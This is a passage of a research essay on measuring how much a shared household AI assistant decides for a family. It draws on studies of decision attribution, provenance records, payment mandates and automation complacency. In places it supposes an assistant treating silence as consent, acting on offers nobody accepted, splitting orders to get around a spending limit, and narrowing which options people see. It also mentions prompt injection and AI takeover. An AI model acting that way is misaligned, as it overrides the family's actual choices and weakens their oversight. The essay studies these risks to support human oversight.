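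Another possibility is that Clara has given up. If, in month 1, Anna reversed five of Clara's six changes within the hour, then Clara got her way only once that month and had already lost most of her influence while her count was still the same as Ben's. A count of the overrides that lasted would have shown this five months earlier. It would also help to record on whose behalf each person made a change. But neither record could show whether Clara is content in month 6. Somebody would have to ask her, preferably without her parents in the room.

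### When people stop objecting

Few studies follow the same homes for long enough to observe people giving up. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao, 2026) comes closest. It draws on interviews about smart homes in Jordan, 30 from 2022 and 28 from 2025, and 16 people took part both times. Participants included domestic workers, members of households that employed such workers, policymakers and activists. Inequality in this setting is extreme. Under Jordan's sponsorship system, migrant domestic workers cannot change employers or resign without their employer's written approval.

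In 2022 the workers more often voiced discomfort with cameras and other monitoring, and some questioned it. By 2025 the homes contained more devices, but the workers objected openly less often and had adapted their behaviour instead. One worker told the researchers, "I cannot say anything," and an activist said that what looks like acceptance "is often survival."

The study concerns surveillance, not suggestions that a person could accept or refuse. Its evidence of change over time is limited because only four of the seven workers interviewed in 2025 had also taken part in 2022, so some of the difference may come from talking to different people. Most family members also depend far less on each other than these workers do on their employers. Still, the study gives an example of objections becoming rarer while surveillance became more intrusive, and override rates in a household could likewise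 fall while an assistant becomes more intrusive.

Domestic workers can have little influence in countries with stronger legal protection too. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 domestic workers in the United Kingdom, reports that such workers often lack the bargaining power to influence how employers install or configure devices. If a family's assistant plans the cleaner's tasks or the nanny's hours, it may be making decisions for someone who has no account and whose objections are never logged. A measure that covers only the family would leave that person out.

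### From thermostats to assistants that converse and plan

Override rates from thermostat studies are a poor guide to how often people would override a household assistant. People feel a cold room within minutes, but they may never learn that an assistant left a cheaper shop out of its comparison. They can also correct a temperature almost immediately, while an unwanted grocery order may have to go back to the shop and a message cannot be unsent. So people would probably override an assistant less often than a thermostat that served them equally badly.

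The unequal control is more likely to carry over, because it comes from who sets up a system and whose instructions take priority. Sharing an assistant such as Google's CC does not give everyone the same influence over its rules. *Strangers in the Room* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of smart speakers in homes, which found that family members kept their existing levels of authority when they used the devices. Those speakers mostly followed commands, whereas an assistant that remembers months of conversation could favour the parent who talks to it most. The thermostat and smart-speaker studies can't show whether this happens.

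Yang and Newman found that the Nest could not distinguish a temperature lowered only for a daughter's visit from a lasting change. They proposed letting people mark such exceptions, but doubted that people would always recognise an exception when they made it. A household assistant may solve this problem by asking whether a change applies to this week or from now on. The answer would also give researchers the person's reason for the override, which thermostat logs lack.

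Conversation makes overrides harder to count. If the assistant suggests lasagne and a parent wonders aloud whether there is something lighter, the parent may be rejecting the suggestion, adding a condition or just thinking. If the assistant then offers a salad and the parent approves it, a log of final approvals would show one accepted suggestion and no overrides, even though the parent's remark changed what the family ate.

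## Reading conversations to see who made each decision

A full transcript would include the parent's remark about the lasagne, but few families would want researchers to read months of their conversations. A language model can read them instead and report only totals, and researchers used this method on hundreds of thousands of conversations in 2026. None of the studies covers an assistant that a household shares, so their methods are more useful here than their percentages.

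### Listing the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. A language model lists every meaningful decision in each transcript and classifies it as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change and what code to write). It then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude, which gives the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions in each session. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

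There are no known correct answers to check these attributions against, and Anthropic notes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to provide them. It instead compared the results with other evidence. Claude took about eight actions after each message when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. One would expect this difference if the attributions are roughly right, but the number of actions also depends on the user's skill. An expert's message typically led to about 12 actions and a novice's to about five, so a person can hand over a lot of work and still make the decisions.

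Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions. That is modest support, since a majority can be little more than half and two models can make the same mistake.

The study leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's use. The household equivalent would be everything an assistant does under a standing rule. Details also tend to matter more in a home than in a software project, since a family will notice which dish it gets for dinner, while someone who wants a working app may not care which file contains the code.

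### A week's dinners

It is hard to tell who made each decision, even in a short conversation. Suppose that on Sunday Anna asks the assistant to plan and shop for five dinners, at least two of them vegetarian, for no more than $90. The assistant asks whether anybody will be out. She answers that Ben is away on Wednesday, so it should plan for two that evening. The assistant proposes lentil soup, chicken tacos, mushroom pasta, fish curry and pizza. Anna doesn't want fish on Thursday, so it offers chickpea curry instead, and she says the menu looks good. The assistant then buys 24 products, choosing the brands and sizes without showing them to her, and reports that the order came to $84. It also offers to restock the breakfast cupboard every Sunday, but Anna doesn't reply to the offer.

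Anna decided five things: the five dinners, the vegetarian minimum, the budget, the meal for two and the ban on fish. The assistant named all five final dishes, which Anna approved, and picked all 24 products, which she never saw, so her share of the decisions depends on how one counts them.

| What counts as one decision | Anna's share if a choice belongs to whoever named it | Anna's share if it belongs to whoever had the final say |
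|---|---|---|
| The whole menu, the whole order | 5 of 7 (71%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Each dish, the whole order | 5 of 11 (45%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Each dish, each product | 5 of 34 (15%) | 10 of 34 (29%) |

Anna therefore made anywhere between 15% and 91% of the decisions in the same conversation, and none of the six counts contains a mistake.

Where we draw the line between planning and execution makes a similar difference. We can see this in the middle row by crediting each choice to whoever named it. If picking a dish is planning, because it settles what the family will eat, Anna made five of the ten planning decisions. If it is execution, because it carries out her request for five dinners, she made all of the planning decisions. Anthropic's distinction between what to do and how to do it allows either reading. The first seems better for a household, since the dishes are most of what the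 family would care about.

The gap between proposing an option and making the final choice also appears in real data. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI model, examines task records from 56 people who worked on the project. AI agents proposed 64.6% of the methods and parameters, but people made the final choice in 85.5% of cases. Depending on which figure was reported alone, either the agents or the people could seem to be in charge. The figures come from AI researchers describing their own work, so they don't indicate what the split would be in a family.

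A household study could define what counts as one decision before anyone reads the transcripts, then record who named each option and who had the final say. It would still need to report more than one total. If the family cares about the coffee and the bread but not the other 22 products, counting all 24 equally would exaggerate the assistant's influence, much as equal weights distorted the older surveys of married couples.

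### Requirements and influence

In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) count requirements instead of decisions. Their tool, CoTrace, treats a goal as a desired outcome and a set of requirements, each of which someone could check with a yes or no. In Anna's case, the outcome is a week of dinners, and one requirement is that the ingredients cost no more than $90.

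CoTrace first uses a language model to identify the outcomes and split each message into single actions, such as asking or suggesting. It labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it or neither. It then extracts the requirements, tracks who created, revised or deleted them, and judges which actions influenced each one. An action has direct influence if it creates or changes a requirement, and indirect influence if it only provides the context that leads to one. For example, Anna created the ban on fish, but the assistant indirectly influenced it by proposing fish curry.

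Each influence receives a score, from 1 to 3 if it is indirect and 4 or 5 if it is direct. The contribution of speaker p to requirement r in role ρ is then

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

where I(a → r) is the influence score of action a, and the sum covers all the actions that p took in that role. CoTrace adds up these contributions across the requirements to find each speaker's share.

Suppose CoTrace finds Anna's five requirements and gives her 5 points for each. Suppose it also gives the assistant 2 points for the question that led to the meal for two and 2 points for the fish curry, and treats both as shaping the goal. Anna then has 25 points and the assistant has 4, which gives the assistant a 14% share in shaping the goal. The dishes would probably add nothing, because CoTrace's instructions say that the content of an answer and one-off decisions are not requirements. The assistant's share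 would be this low even though it named every dish and picked every product.

Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Depending on the type of task, the models did 11–26% of the goal-shaping and nearly all of the execution. They rarely set the overall goal but contributed more to individual requirements. A model could therefore have a low share of goal-shaping and still make most of the small choices, which in a household may include what everyone eats.

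In simulations where AI models played both the user and the assistant, the assistant normally created 31% of the requirements. Its share rose to 70% when the researchers told the simulated user to be tentative and reveal its preferences gradually. Real families may be vague in other ways, but the result fits the idea that an assistant makes more of the decisions when instructions leave more unspecified.

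### Why a quiet agent can look less influential

Kim and colleagues compared the chatbot conversations with logs of people working alongside agents. They found that the agents shaped goals less than the chatbots did, even though agents act by themselves.

| Share of requirements created by the AI | Chatbots | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

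The two sets of logs came from different users and systems, which could explain some of the difference. The researchers therefore ran 288 simulations, changing only whether the assistant had to send a message before using a tool. Assistants that had to send a message first contributed directly to 43% of the requirements, compared with 25% for those that didn't.

Kim and colleagues conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. Their explanation is that writing a message gives an assistant a chance to propose next steps. When the agents in the simulations could choose whether to write, they usually wrote after acting, mostly to report what they had done.

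CoTrace counts only requirements that somebody states in the conversation. If an assistant says, "I'll stick to organic vegetables," CoTrace may count that as a requirement, but it may record nothing if the assistant buys organic vegetables without saying so. Some of the difference between chatbots and agents could therefore come from what they mention. A study that relied on CoTrace might conclude that a household assistant had become less influential when it was making just as many decisions but mentioning fewer of them.

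CoTrace's results also depend on the model that does the judging. One of the researchers checked a sample of its output from 37 conversations and found it at least 92% accurate at every stage. The errors included cases where a user stated a broad goal, the assistant worked out the details and CoTrace credited the user. Vague requests are common at home, so this error could overstate how much people decide.

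Results from other judges differed more. GPT-5.2, the researchers' main judge, traced 37% of requirements to the assistant. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, traced 77% and divided the conversations into about 2.7 times as many requirements. Larger models' results were closer to GPT-5.2's, but anyone comparing a family's transcripts from January and June should use the same judge for both.

### How people judge their own part

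Kim and colleagues also asked ten people to use a chatbot to plan a day trip for their visiting parents. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they and the chatbot had contributed, then did so again after looking at CoTrace's analysis of their conversation. The example in the question about execution was "determining where to go or not to go", so the question covered choices that many people would call planning.

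After seeing the analysis, participants on average rated their own contribution to execution 1.8 points lower and the chatbot's 0.5 points higher. Their views of who had shaped the goal also changed, but not in a consistent direction. Nine of the ten said the tool helped them notice things they had been unaware of. One participant agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions."

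The change doesn't prove that the second ratings were more accurate. Participants had just seen the tool's scores and may have moved their own ratings closer to them, and there was no comparison group. One participant accepted having done nothing to execute the plan, but had used the chatbot's suggestions as a template and picked from them. The participant complained that the tool "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items."

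The objection is fair, because if the assistant offers three dishes and Anna thinks about which one Clara would eat, Anna has done more than approve a suggestion. Ye (2026) similarly argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a record of contributions to professional work can show where a judgment came from, but not whether a person has understood it and taken responsibility for it.

An experiment in which the researchers knew who had done what gives stronger evidence that people misremember their own part. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 participants think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and write a sentence about each. They used a chatbot for the ideas, for the sentences, for both or for neither. A week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

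People had the most difficulty identifying an idea's source when they and the chatbot had shared the work. Compared with ideas that participants had thought of and written up alone, the odds of naming the source correctly were 95% lower when the chatbot had helped with the idea and the participant had written the sentence. They were 86% lower when the participant had thought of the idea and the chatbot had written the sentence. Odds differ from probabilities, so 95% lower odds would, for example, reduce a 90% chance of being right to about 31%. Participants also overestimated how well they had done.

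Shared work of this kind is normal with a household assistant. The assistant might suggest a trip to the lake, and a parent might then decide when to leave, what to pack and whom to invite. By the following weekend, the parent could sincerely remember the whole trip as their own idea. The effect may be weaker at home, because participants in the experiment had to keep track of 40 similar ideas and a family trip is more memorable. Still, researchers who ask "Who first named the option you ended up with?" should ask within a day or so. If the answer and the transcript disagree about who mentioned something first, they should trust the transcript.

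### Influence on personal matters

Counting decisions can't show whether the assistant's influence was harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They distinguish three kinds of distortion. A person may come to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that don't reflect their values, or act against those values.

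A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion, or whether a conversation could plausibly lead to it. They looked separately for evidence that distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. The table combines their results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study. The household examples are invented.

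| Distortion | How it might arise in a family | Severe potential | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a parent's unfounded suspicion about a teacher | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | A parent lets the assistant decide whether a grandmother is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | A parent sends her a harsh message that the assistant wrote, and regrets it | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

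The last figure can exceed the one beside it because the researchers looked for evidence of actual distortion in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential. They think actual distortion is probably more common than they found, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Severe cases were rare overall but milder ones were not, and the rates of both depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. Coding sessions are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a parent asks how to handle a quarrel with a sister. In most of the cases Sharma and colleagues describe, users asked for this kind of guidance, with questions such as "what should I do?", and accepted it with little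 resistance.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was below average when there was evidence that users had made distorted value judgments or acted against their values, partly because regret was one of the main signs the researchers looked for. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs still received a larger share of positive ratings than average. A family's satisfaction with its assistant is therefore weak evidence that the assistant hasn't distorted the family's judgment.

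The study is less informative about everyday household choices. On the scale for actions, help with low-stakes tasks counts as no distortion, so an assistant could choose every dinner for a year and still receive the lowest rating. Sharma and colleagues also do not regard deference as harmful in itself, which allows for people choosing to delegate. The ratings are approximate. The classifier came within one level of a human's rating in over 95% of cases, but there were only four levels, so calling a mild case "none" would count as agreement.

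### What happens outside the conversation

The transcript of Anna's Sunday conversation shows that the groceries cost $84, but not which products the assistant bought or passed over. If the assistant later restocks the cupboard by itself, there may be no conversation to analyse. To see those choices, researchers would need records made at the time of each action.

Families also settle many things away from the assistant. If Clara complained about fish at breakfast, Anna was passing on her daughter's wish, but a classifier would credit Anna. A language model could, in principle, analyse the breakfast conversation too. *Analyzing Human Heuristics and Strategies in Everyday Decision-Making Conversations* (2026) uses one to code the strategies in real conversations between people making everyday decisions. But recording a family's breakfasts is far more intrusive than analysing messages the assistant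 already stores. Asking Anna and Clara separately where the ban on fish came from would usually be better.

The transcript also doesn't show what happened later in the week. The family may have thrown away the lentil soup and ordered a takeaway. Anna may also have said "looks good" without reading the whole menu.

Her silence about the breakfast cupboard is harder to code. She may have missed the offer, disliked it or meant to think about it, but she didn't accept it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, tested whether AI agents distinguish silence from acceptance. They created pairs of long conversation histories in which an assistant made the same proposal, such as declining all future sales pitches. The user accepted it in one history and ignored it in the other. When a matching situation arose later, the agent should have acted in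 the first case and asked in the second. With existing memory systems, no model did both in more than 23% of pairs.

Memory could make the problem worse. With one combination of model and memory system, agents carried out 26% of the proposals that users had ignored. This rose to 53% when the researchers also supplied the text of the assistant's earlier proposals. Stating whether the user had accepted each proposal helped several models, though they still made many mistakes.

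Researchers who code household transcripts should likewise mark each suggestion as accepted, ignored, revised or accepted within limits. People seem able to apply such labels consistently, since two annotators in Chen and colleagues' study reached an agreement score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. However, the histories they labeled had been written to differ in how suggestions were received, and conversations in real families are less clear.

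The labels also need to cover more than one conversation. Suppose the assistant stores its own offer to restock the cupboard as one of Anna's preferences. Three weeks later, it starts restocking and says it is following her instructions. A classifier that reads only the new transcript would probably conclude that Anna had set a standing rule. To detect that she hadn't, it would also need the transcript from the Sunday when she didn't reply to the offer.

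## Records of permission and cause

If the assistant starts restocking Anna's breakfast cupboard, the shop's receipt will show a purchase on her account, but not that she never replied to the offer. A provenance record could show this, because it records what caused an action and on whose authority the assistant took it.

Permission and cause can come from different places. Suppose Anna asks the assistant to buy the ingredients for a cake, and it buys the brand of butter that a recipe website recommends. Anna gave permission to buy butter, but the website determined the brand. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) distinguishes the structure that traces who passed authority to whom from the one that traces where the information behind an action came from. The paper reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented systems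 reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards.

### What a record must contain

A record needs at least six entries to show who made a decision. The table shows these entries for an invented first breakfast order.

| Entry | What it should contain | The breakfast order |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that started the action | A weekly timer, Sunday at 9 a.m. |
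| Instruction | The person's words, and who said them | None |
| Standing rule | Its wording, author, date and later changes | "Restock breakfast every Sunday", written by the assistant |
| Options considered | What the assistant found and what it ruled out | 64 cereals found, one chosen |
| Approval | What the person saw and how they replied | Anna saw the offer and didn't reply |
| Action | What the assistant did, with evidence | Six products for $31, with the shop's receipt |

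The assistant wrote the standing rule and nobody accepted it, so this order was not based on a choice Anna made. Without the entries for the rule and the approval, the order would look like an ordinary weekly one from her account.

The assistant has to save these entries as it acts, because any explanation it gives afterwards may be a guess.

A good result doesn't show that the assistant had the right authority for it. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tested this with MATRIX, a layer of fixed software rules that records what AI agents rely on. In one test, agents with and without MATRIX chose every expected action, but they differed in whether they cited documents with no authority over the decision. A household assistant could similarly buy the right oat milk under a rule that Anna had already cancelled, and nobody would notice until she wanted something else.

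MATRIX also records which later decisions depend on an earlier one. After a policy changed, these records reduced the number of tasks agents had to repeat from 18 to 3 across three runs. If Clara developed a nut allergy, her family could use the same kind of record to find every standing order that relied on their old instructions.

These experiments were small, and Salas wrote the test cases. In a further test on new synthetic files, MATRIX's rule for detecting incomplete files caught every incomplete file but also blocked every complete one. A fixed list of required entries could fail in the same way in a household whose habits its designers did not foresee. Salas also notes that if a model relies on the wrong policy, the record can faithfully preserve that mistake.

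### PROV and Home Assistant

A general vocabulary for such records already exists. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV in 2013. It describes the past in terms of entities (such as a shopping list or an order), activities (such as choosing a cereal) and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. Standard relations connect them:

- *used* and *wasGeneratedBy* link an activity to what went into it and what came out of it.
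- *wasDerivedFrom* links one entity to an earlier one, such as an order to a shopping list.
- *wasStartedBy* links an activity to its trigger.
- *wasAssociatedWith* links an activity to the agent responsible for it, and can name the plan that the agent followed.
- *actedOnBehalfOf* links an agent to whoever delegated the work.

The last relation covers permission, and the first three cover most of the causes. In the butter example, the assistant acted on behalf of Anna, and the order was derived from the website's recipe. PROV can record such statements but does not verify them. An assistant that mistook Anna's silence for consent could record that it restocked the cupboard on her behalf, and the entry would be valid PROV.

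Jatinder Singh, Jennifer Cobbe and Chris Norval applied this approach to accountability in *Decision Provenance* (2019). They proposed recording the chain of inputs that leads to a decision and the effects that follow, even when the chain runs through systems owned by different organisations. A household needs such a record too, because a school's email may lead to a calendar entry and then to a packed-lunch order, and three companies may hold the records.

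Home Assistant, a widely used open-source program for controlling smart homes, already keeps a simple record of causes. It attaches a "context" to each event and each change in a device's state. Each context has its own identifier and can also hold the identifiers of a parent context and a user. If Anna turns on the hall light in the app, the context includes her user identifier. If an automation turns it on because the front door opened, the user field is empty and the parent identifier links the change to the door's opening. If somebody presses the switch on the wall, both fields are usually empty.

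This would help researchers separate people's changes from automatic ones, which many thermostat logs do not allow. But the user identifier belongs to an account, so it may not show who made a change. In one of the Taiwanese families described earlier, a mother could change the air conditioner's schedule only through her husband's phone, and a record like Home Assistant's would have attributed her changes to him. Similarly, if an AI assistant controlled the home through Anna's account, her identifier would appear on changes she never asked for. Giving the assistant its own account would prevent this.

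The context also doesn't record who wrote an automation or what else that person considered. Home Assistant keeps its detailed history for only ten days by default, while a standing rule may be months old. Researchers would need to save the rules and every change to them separately.

### Who signs a purchase

Records of purchases have to satisfy shops and banks as well as the household. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let shops and banks verify what a person has allowed an AI agent to buy. Google later released version 0.2 and donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for signing in and paying. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) dates the announcement of the donation to 28 April 2026. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* still described version 0.2 in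 August.

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the contents of an order, and a payment mandate covers the payment. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising one particular purchase. The signature makes any later change to a mandate detectable.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In direct mode, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs its exact contents. The person then sees the purchase on a separate screen that no language model controls and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. In autonomous mode, the person approves only a set of constraints and can then leave. The agent later finds a purchase that meets the constraints and signs it with its own key. The shop and the payment companies check the purchase against the constraints before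 it goes through.

The signature on a purchase doesn't show who chose what to buy, so it can be wrong to credit direct purchases to the person and autonomous ones to the assistant. In the autonomous example from AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and *Payment Mandate*, a person allows an agent to buy one model of gold trainers from one shop for up to $200. The agent buys them for $199 and signs the purchase, but the person has already decided nearly everything about it. In direct mode, Anna could use one signature to approve a cart of 24 products that the assistant had picked.

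Even the constraints may come from the assistant. The assistant works out what the person wants, a step AP2 does not cover, and then drafts the mandate. In autonomous mode it must repeat back what it thinks it should buy, so the person can correct a misunderstanding. But if Anna asks for cereal and the assistant drafts a list of 16 acceptable cereals, the list will look like her own once she approves it.

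The person's signature may not come from their own key. AP2's *Flow Examples* includes an arrangement in which the company that provides the agent signs with its key after the person approves, so anyone who relies on the record has to trust that company. Mastercard has contributed a related system, Verifiable Intent, which links a person to a cryptographic key, often through their own device. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that the system provides evidence of "what the user actually approved".

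AP2 is designed mainly to limit damage. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which malicious instructions reach an agent through, for example, hidden text on a web page. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and uses constraints to limit the worst outcome, even if the agent chooses badly. If a family's assistant picked a poor cereal within those constraints, the record would show no violation.

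The privacy rules also restrict what researchers can learn from a shop. If Anna's mandate lists 16 cereals, the agent must reveal only what the shop needs to check the purchase, which could be a single cereal. The rest appear as coded entries, possibly mixed with decoys. To find out how much choice the assistant had, researchers would need the full mandate from the household.

Access to these records may improve. In 2026, EMVCo, which manages technical standards for payment cards, released a draft framework for purchases by AI agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that the framework's proposed services would let the companies involved in a payment register and retrieve what a consumer had authorised, including after the purchase.

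### Measuring the room left open

A full list of acceptable products makes the room left open countable. Suppose a shop sells 64 cereals, and Anna asks for one without added sugar, which leaves 16. We can measure how much each side narrowed the choice in bits, where one bit halves the number of options. Going from 64 cereals to one takes six halvings, since log₂ 64 = 6. They divide as follows:

Anna: log₂(64 / 16) = 2 bits

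A: log₂ 16 = 4 bits

Anna therefore fixed a third of the choice. If she had named two cereals she would accept, she would have fixed five of the six bits.

Measuring decisions in bits avoids one problem with counting them, which is that the same shopping trip can count as one decision or as 24. If the assistant picks one of four cereal brands and then one of that brand's four varieties, it makes two decisions instead of a single choice among 16 cereals, but it still fixes 2 + 2 = 4 bits.

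However, the calculation wrongly treats all 64 cereals as equally likely. An instruction fixes −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability that the purchase would have met the instruction anyway. If the family would have bought a cereal without added sugar half the time anyway, Anna's instruction fixed one bit instead of two.

The assistant's picks may be uneven too. Suppose it chooses one of the 16 cereals seven times out of eight and otherwise picks equally among the other 15. The average uncertainty about its choice, which information theorists call entropy, is then

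(7/8) log₂(8/7) + (1/8) log₂(8 × 15) ≈ 1.03 bits

This is much less than four bits, but it doesn't mean that the assistant has less influence. It may favour that cereal because the family loves it or because the manufacturer pays for the recommendation. An assistant that always bought the sponsored cereal would score zero bits even though it made every choice. Equal weights are therefore better for measuring how much choice an instruction leaves the assistant, though they can't show how the assistant uses it.

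The family may also not care which of the 16 cereals it gets. If only added sugar matters to them, the 64 cereals amount to two options, and Anna has fixed the only bit. If Clara also cares whether the cereal contains nuts, and each of the two groups includes cereals with and without them, there are four options, and the assistant fixes one of the two bits. The assistant's share of the decision therefore depends on whose preferences count, so researchers should ask every member of the household which differences matter. They should ask before the delivery arrives, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily defended choices they had not made.

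The starting number of options is also debatable. If four shops each sell 64 different cereals, there are 256 options, which makes eight bits instead of the six for a single shop. The extra two bits count as Anna's if she named the shop, and as the assistant's if it did. We also can't simply add up bits from different kinds of purchase, because deciding four bits of a cereal choice matters much less than deciding four bits of a summer holiday choice.

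### Who can settle a purchase

The room left open describes one instruction at a time, but a family may also want to know how much it has authorised the assistant to settle overall. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) offers a way to describe this. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the research institute RAND, developed their model for collective decisions in government, the economy and society. The model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

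In Moon and Boudreaux's model, a decisive coalition is a group that can settle a matter, and a minimal coalition is one that would stop being decisive if any member left. They propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

To adapt their model to a home, we can call a coalition decisive if its members can make a purchase go ahead without anybody else. Suppose the parents, Anna and Ben, and the assistant can each buy anything up to a spending limit alone, but anything above it needs both parents. Up to the limit, Anna, Ben and the assistant are each a minimal decisive coalition on their own. Above it, the only minimal decisive coalition is the two parents together.

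Now suppose the family makes 40 purchases a month and spends $3,000. Eighteen purchases cost $20 each, twelve cost $70, seven cost $120 and three cost $320. The table shows what happens if the parents raise the limit and the purchases stay the same.

| | $50 limit | $100 limit | $250 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases the assistant can settle alone | 18 of 40 (45%) | 30 of 40 (75%) | 37 of 40 (93%) |
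| Share of spending on these purchases | 12% | 40% | 68% |
| Average size of a minimal coalition | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

Raising the limit changes all three metrics. The assistant can settle more purchases, the average minimal coalition gets smaller, and more purchases have a minimal coalition with no human in it. Doubling the limit from $50 to $100 gives the assistant control over 12 more purchases but more than triples the money it controls. Clara isn't in a minimal coalition at any limit, so the parents' debate about how much to trust the assistant doesn't affect her formal authority.

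These figures show what the assistant is allowed to do, which could differ from what it does. It might ask Anna about every purchase over $20 even with a $250 limit, or get around a $50 limit by splitting a $90 order into two of $45. Surapani and colleagues regard limiting the combined effect of many actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising AI agents. AP2 partly addresses this problem for payments with a total budget and a maximum number of uses, so a family could allow $50 per purchase but no more than $400 a month.

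Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human agency. Fewer people may take part in decisions, AI systems may gain decision-making power, or AI systems may control which alternatives people see. Raising the spending limit is an example of the second, but in a family it may also be chosen delegation if the parents understand the change and can reverse it.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A household without any AI could match that description if one parent controlled all the money, so it matters who is in the coalition. The end state is also less likely to be permanent in a home. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains that an AI in control might not return power, that people might lose the skills to use it, and that removing an embedded AI could be costly. Parents can usually lower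 a spending limit in a minute. Losing skills seems a more realistic concern for them, since someone who hasn't planned a week's meals for three years may find it hard to start again.

### Options that never appear

The coalition figures can miss the third route, which Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. Suppose the family needs a vacuum cleaner that costs more than the limit. The assistant finds 64 suitable models and shows the parents four, and they choose one. Both parents must agree, so an analysis of their permission settings would attribute no part of the decision to the assistant. But choosing one model from 64 takes six bits of information. The assistant contributed four by reducing the list to four models, and the parents contributed two by choosing among those.

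Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three mechanisms, because people do not know about the options that an AI excludes. Consumers also seem more willing to allow it than to let an agent pay. PYMNTS reports that 56% would let AI agents search for and compare products, while 37% would let them authorise payments. Someone who allows only the search and comparison keeps final approval but may give up much of the choice.

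The assistant may have removed 60 vacuum cleaners from the shortlist because the parents had asked it to exclude models too loud for a flat, in which case it was partly carrying out their choice. To distinguish this from favouring a sponsor, researchers would need a record of the full search results and the rule that excluded each model. That record would still omit models the search never found, such as those sold only by a shop that blocks the assistant, but researchers could look for these by running their own search on the same day.

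### Where the record stops

Even if the family's assistant recorded all six entries for every action, with genuine signatures and complete search results, an approval would not show whether Anna read what she approved. It would show only that her phone displayed a list of 24 products and that she touched the fingerprint sensor. If she approved the list within two seconds, she can't have read much of it, but if she took two minutes, she might have been answering the door.

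Who appears to have made a decision also depends on when the record begins. Suppose the assistant suggests the same granola every week from January to March, and in April Anna asks for it by name. If the record begins with her request, she has fixed all six bits and the assistant has merely carried out her choice. A longer record would show that the suggestions came first, but not that they caused her request, because she might have discovered the granola at a friend's house and asked for it anyway.

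## Testing whether people check what they approve

To test whether Anna reads the list of 24 products she approves, researchers can put an error in it and see whether she notices. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people catch automated systems' mistakes, first in simulated cockpits and control rooms and more recently with AI agents.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Automation bias is the tendency to let such a system replace one's own attention and judgement. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. The family makes an error of omission if they miss Clara's dental appointment because the assistant didn't mention it. Anna makes an error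 of commission if she approves a nut cereal because the assistant suggested it, even though Clara is allergic to nuts.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine detected some malfunctions and missed others. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-reliability group were much worse at detecting the routine's failures than those in the variable-reliability group. When monitoring was their only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether reliability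 was constant or variable.

Parents often approve an assistant's suggestions while cooking or getting children ready for school, so they also have competing tasks. But the simulation required continuous monitoring, whereas a family might look at a shopping list once a week. The 20-minute figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a family would stop checking.

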